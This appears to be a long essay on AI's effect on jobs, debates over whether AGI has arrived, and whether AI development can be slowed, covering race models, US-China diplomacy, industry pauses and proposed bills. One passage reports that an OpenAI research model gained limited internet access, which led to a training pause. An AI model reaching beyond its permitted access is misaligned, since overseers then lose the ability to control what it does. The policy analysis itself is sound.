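If machines can do so much office work, there should be some effect on the labour market. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 17,000 a month, compared with the well over 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

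Such counts depend on what companies choose to say. A manager who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI because it makes the company sound modern. But a company that doesn't mention AI in its regulatory filings, or that stops replacing people who leave, will not appear in the count.

Even if AI had caused five times as many cuts, they would amount to well under 1 per cent of American jobs, much less than one might expect from the test scores alone.

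### Why doing the tasks is not the same as taking the job

Part of the explanation is that someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking a machine's attempt takes one, and the expert does the whole task if the attempt fails. With a machine that succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.15 × 7 hours, or about two. With one that succeeds 16 per cent of the time, the average is 1 + 0.84 × 7, or 6.9 hours, so the machine saves almost no time. This is why a modest improvement in reliability can suddenly make AI useful for a job after years when it wasn't.

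Even with the better machine, the company still needs experts, but for less than a third as much time per task. It could therefore dismiss most of them, unless customers want more work at the lower price. Keeping all of them busy would take about 3.4 times as much work. Demand might grow that much for software, but probably not for tax returns.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Cost may not be an obstacle for long, because Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5 per cent of the cost.

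The number of workers still needed also depends on how employers divide the work. If machines can do nine-tenths of what receptionists do, a hospital with ten of them may manage with one or two, but a dentist with only one still needs somebody at the front desk. The law also requires a person for some jobs, such as signing an audit or staffing a Japanese nursing home.

New technology also takes time to change how companies work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that close to 53 per cent of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. But a person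 can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a company may need years to reorganise a department around one, so a model that passed a test could not have replaced many people within six months.

People can also move to work that machines still do relatively badly. Import AI describes the future of employment as a race between AI's growing abilities and people's growing comparative advantage. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work. This benefits freelancers who get those projects, but the finding doesn't show what happened to freelancers whose clients now use ChatGPT instead.

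### Whether human-level AI is already here

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the beginning of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

There is a serious case for calling current AI models intelligent. One model can now prove theorems, repair software and write a legal memo, and no single person does all of that well. A physicist who can't draw is still intelligent, so it seems unfair to deny that a machine is intelligent because it can't transcribe music. Chen and colleagues relied on a similar comparison in their *Nature* article.

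Astra has also done well at learning unfamiliar tasks quickly, which critics long thought language models could not do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim themselves. About 500 members of the public tried them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

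ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Success at small games is only limited evidence of that ability, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop also said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

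A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and stores what it has done. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for tracking long sessions, but 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let the model keep only the notes it chose to write. TNW complained that people, including its own reporters, had compared the higher figure with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in two months. An employer, however, would care only about the higher score, because it would be buying the model and the harness together.

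OpenAI's definition of AGI, machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is harder to meet than the launch suggested. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. A machine that did all of these jobs perfectly would still do less than half of the country's work, whether measured by jobs or by wages. Counting tasks instead of jobs would raise the share somewhat, because nurses and shop managers also do paperwork. But Astra almost certainly doesn't meet the definition if physical work counts. If only computer work counts, the Remote Labor Index is the best reason to doubt that Astra meets it, though those results are several months old and Astra may do much better than the models tested.

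*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions. It finds that the systems of 2025 did not meet the psychological definition, which requires matching a well-educated adult in every ability, because their abilities were uneven. The table separates the disagreements that more evidence could settle from those it couldn't.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
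|---|---|---|
| Does physical work count? | Definition | Saying so in advance |
| Can a very strong ability make up for a missing one? | Definition | Choosing a rule for combining scores |
| Must the machine match a typical person, an expert or the best? | Definition | Naming the comparison |
| Do notes and searches count as memory? | Partly definition | Testing whether a model with notes improves at a job as a new employee does |
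| Can current models complete vaguely described projects? | Fact | Human grading of the newest models on real commissions |
| Could one do a particular office job for a year? | Fact | A trial in an ordinary workplace |
| Has AI caused the recent layoffs? | Fact | Comparing similar companies that did and didn't adopt it |

Much of the public argument concerns the first three rows. Brockman and Knoop could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. The year-long trial would be more informative than further argument about the word. It resembles Nilsson's 1996 proposal for an office robot, except that it does not require a machine that moves around.

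By Nilsson's measure, human-level AI has not arrived. Current models can do much of the work of the programmer, paralegal and proofreader in his sample of occupations, but the work of the dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide requires a body. He gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do about 80 per cent of human jobs by 2030, his earliest date. Software that could perfectly do every American job that can be done from home would cover less than half of that share, so reaching it by 2030 now depends largely on robots.

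## Whether anyone could decide not to build it (2013–2026)

Nilsson's dates assume that people will keep building more capable machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, think this assumption is safe because nobody could stop the building. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They wrote that people can put barriers in the stream's way, but it will eventually reach the bottom.

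### Why Mechanize thinks the outcome is fixed

Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, so Americans would have had telephones even if Bell had given up. Societies with no contact also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, rectangular street grids and a concept of zero.

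Barnett and colleagues think AI is following the same pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They expect competition to push companies and countries to adopt machines that can work without people, because those that refused would fall behind. A vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

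These examples show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. They are weaker evidence that people can't hold a technology back, because a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out any idea that several people considered and all dropped. Similar knowledge also doesn't always lead to the same technology. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Bell needed only a workshop, and no government could have watched every workshop. But training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a government could watch the very few factories that can make them.

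Other critics objected to the determinism itself. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that humanity has been getting better at acting together, and that a better-coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) argued that people can at least develop some technologies sooner than others. *Water Above the Ocean* largely agreed that technology determines what societies are like, but found "no evidence or argument" for Mechanize's further claim that full automation would turn out well.

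Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and delay matters more than their image of the stream suggests. If people delayed human-level AI by fifty years, most adults alive today would never see it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the engineers' choices affect when it happens.

### Technologies that people held back

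Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, had already argued that restraint is fairly common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed valuable technologies that people had slowed because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. Grace also thought economic forces were weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

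One of her examples is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. In the 1960s a few children in an American vaccine trial developed rheumatic fever. The Food and Drug Administration then stopped such trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, and nobody had licensed a vaccine by the time Grace wrote. The restraint lasted because one agency controlled access to the largest drug market, and a company that broke the rule could not have sold its vaccine. The case shows that people can hold back something very valuable, and that doing so can be a mistake.

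Genetic engineers stopped for a much shorter time. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on precautions, and the work resumed. The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and the researchers knew one another, expected to start again soon, and were the people most likely to be infected by anything that escaped.

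Mechanize's examples of failed restraint include strong encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his program spread abroad, but never charged him. Restraint failed because anyone could copy the software for free, and because companies needed it to take payments online. Britain's attempt to stop exports of textile machinery failed for a similar reason. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and took them to America in 1789. But Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself, so its failure doesn't show what would have happened if every government had wanted to do without them.

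Nuclear weapons best support Mechanize's case, since several countries built them despite knowing what they could do. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them now. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Uranium and plutonium of the necessary purity are hard to make, inspectors can look for them, and many governments preferred an ally's protection to building their own bomb. This history offers more hope of limiting how many people have a dangerous machine than of stopping the first one from being built.

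| Condition | Where it helped restraint | Where its absence defeated restraint | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can build it | Bomb-grade uranium is hard to make | Anyone could copy encryption software | Few companies can train one, but anyone with the files can copy it |
| The builder gains slowly | A cloned child takes a generation to grow up | Cotton mills made money quickly | Customers start paying at once |
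| Something else can do the job | Coal and gas can replace nuclear power | Nothing else protected online payments | Specialised tools can do part of the work |
| The builder shares the danger | Biologists could have infected themselves | Foreign mill owners saw no danger | People disagree about how great it is |

Barnett and colleagues emphasise the second and third conditions. They point out that countries could give up nuclear power because they had other fuels, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI looks hard to restrain on both counts. Grace emphasises the last condition. She wrote that almost nobody eats sand, and that this requires no treaty because people know it would be bad for them. If people knew that a machine would probably kill its builders, they would have as little reason to build it.

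### Why a close race leads to more risk

Few builders expect near-certain death, however, and people will accept a moderate danger if they fear that a rival will otherwise win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this form of the race argument mathematically. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
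2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

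Suppose two teams have skills of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team took every precaution, its score would be 0.5, and the weaker team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. The stronger team would then lower its own safety, and this would continue until the weaker team had no precautions left and scored 1.2. The stronger team could match that score with a safety level of 0.3, and would win with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead in skill were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 10 per cent. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

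Surprisingly, teams in the model take more risks when they know more. The table gives the average chance of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, but *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same as the first, but *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
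| The same as the first, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to drop a precaution. Cutting its safety from 100 to 99 per cent would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but would add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out. A team that knows it is weak, however, has a reason to gamble, and a team that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

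AI companies roughly fit the last column, since they publish test results for each new model and independent testers rank them. The race is also close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Secrecy might not make them safer, though. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can prevent rivals from trusting one another, and in their model less enmity always lowers the risk.

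The model leaves out an important option, because every team has to race. Grace used a simpler game in which each side can decide not to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, it takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose 10. These are one side's average gains and losses:

| | The rival builds | The rival doesn't build |
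|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by matching its rival, so if both build or both hold back, neither has a reason to change course alone. With the same payoffs, each side should build whatever its rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and hold back whatever its rival does if the chance is above 90 per cent. These thresholds depend on invented numbers. If extinction were ten times worse than losing everything to the rival, the lower threshold would fall from 45 to about 8 per cent.

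Whether a government is in an ordinary arms race depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A government that expects a 1 per cent chance of disaster will see a race, while one that expects a 30 per cent chance will see a shared interest in stopping. Governments can also misjudge each other, and one that wants to hold back will still build if it believes its rival is sure to.

### What the United States and China are racing for

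The race model also assumes that the race can be won. That might be true of AGI, if the first country to have it could prevent others from catching up. But a country that adopts a useful technology second still gets most of the benefit, as happened with electricity, so a government that mainly wants wider use of AI has less reason to drop precautions in order to be first.

Official documents suggest that the US and Chinese governments have mostly wanted wider use and commercial leadership. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, described a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the standards. Most of the plan's measures concerned regulation, data centres, electricity, exports and adoption, and it set no target for AGI. A month later, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set a goal of more than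 70 per cent of the country using AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

There is also some evidence of a race to AGI. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said the country should attach importance to developing AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. But neither statement came with a budget or a deadline, whereas the AI Plus plan had numerical targets.

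The American government's vocabulary has since become harder to interpret. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in September telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. An official who mentions superintelligence may now mean an ordinary chatbot. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence without defining it when they met in Shenzhen in November.

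Trump and Xi have also made some modest agreements about safety. In September they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The leaders then agreed on "minimum guardrails". None of these agreements is known to limit what either country may build, and the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the leaders met.

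Trump and Xi seem to disagree about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China has not welcomed every proposal to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", and a country that is behind in AI does have reason to be suspicious when the country ahead proposes that everyone slow down.

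The race to build AGI is therefore mostly between companies, and governments support their own for broader reasons. This makes restraint a little easier, because a government can regulate its own companies but not a rival state. But a government that wants its companies to sell more AI abroad may be reluctant to hold them back.

### Attempts to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with tens of thousands of others. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and the statement proposed no way to enforce the ban.

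Employees of those companies made a more cautious request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that progress could then become too fast to control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had led the work on ChatGPT.

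That September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. According to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells them chips, had objected two days earlier. On 29 September, all five leaders' companies and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and it relies on the companies to police themselves.

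OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company can evidently stop when it wants to, but this pause was a response to an incident and lasted eleven days, until OpenAI had new precautions in place.

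Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

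Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, though he thought the estimate from his group's model was slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so a run starting in January can use better methods than one starting in November could have.

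The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland predicted it would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85.

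Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposed a complete halt to AI development as infeasible. He also thinks it undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits of powerful AI are so great. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

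They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Even the delay Amodei hopes for could use up the American lead over China unless China also slowed down, which is presumably why he wants both talks with China and restrictions on its chip supply.

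### Proposed laws

A law could bind every company in one country, so that none of them would fall behind a domestic rival by being careful. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days, as Parekh recounts. But that didn't stop anyone from training new models.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further by proposing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

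Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three less drastic proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under each of them, a regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate leading models and could block dangerous ones. They differ in other respects:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
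- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Eighteen months is a long time in this field. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and announced GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. None of the proposals is law, and any bill Congress passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. All three would let companies keep building more capable AI, but would give officials the power to object to a particular model. This is closer to how the FDA treats drugs than to how countries treat human cloning.

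### What the public wants and what delay costs

The October 2025 statement made strong public support a condition for building superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults at about the same time, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence and 16 per cent disagreed.

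Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and a condition like "proven safe" is hard to object to. But Gallup found something similar in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to lead the world in AI. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Americans seem to want caution, though these polls don't show how much they would give up for it. Many of them also use the products that help to pay for AGI. Someone can sincerely oppose superhuman AI and still pay $20 a month for a chatbot, because cancelling one subscription wouldn't stop anyone from building it. A law would let people who feel this way act together.

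The best argument against delay is that people would die waiting for the cures that Amodei and the founders of Mechanize expect AI to bring. If they are right, delay could cause far more deaths than the FDA's restriction on strep A trials did.

A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose human-level AI would prevent all of those deaths, and the only danger is that it kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction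 in risk.

So the argument is decisive only for someone who thinks that AI is already very safe, or that waiting would not make it safer. Specialised systems could also find some of the cures in the meantime. But delay is more dangerous for older people. An 80-year-old American has about a one in twenty chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old has about one in a thousand. An 80-year-old who cared only about their own survival would accept a year's delay only if it reduced the risk from AI by about five percentage points, fifty times the reduction a 20-year-old would need.
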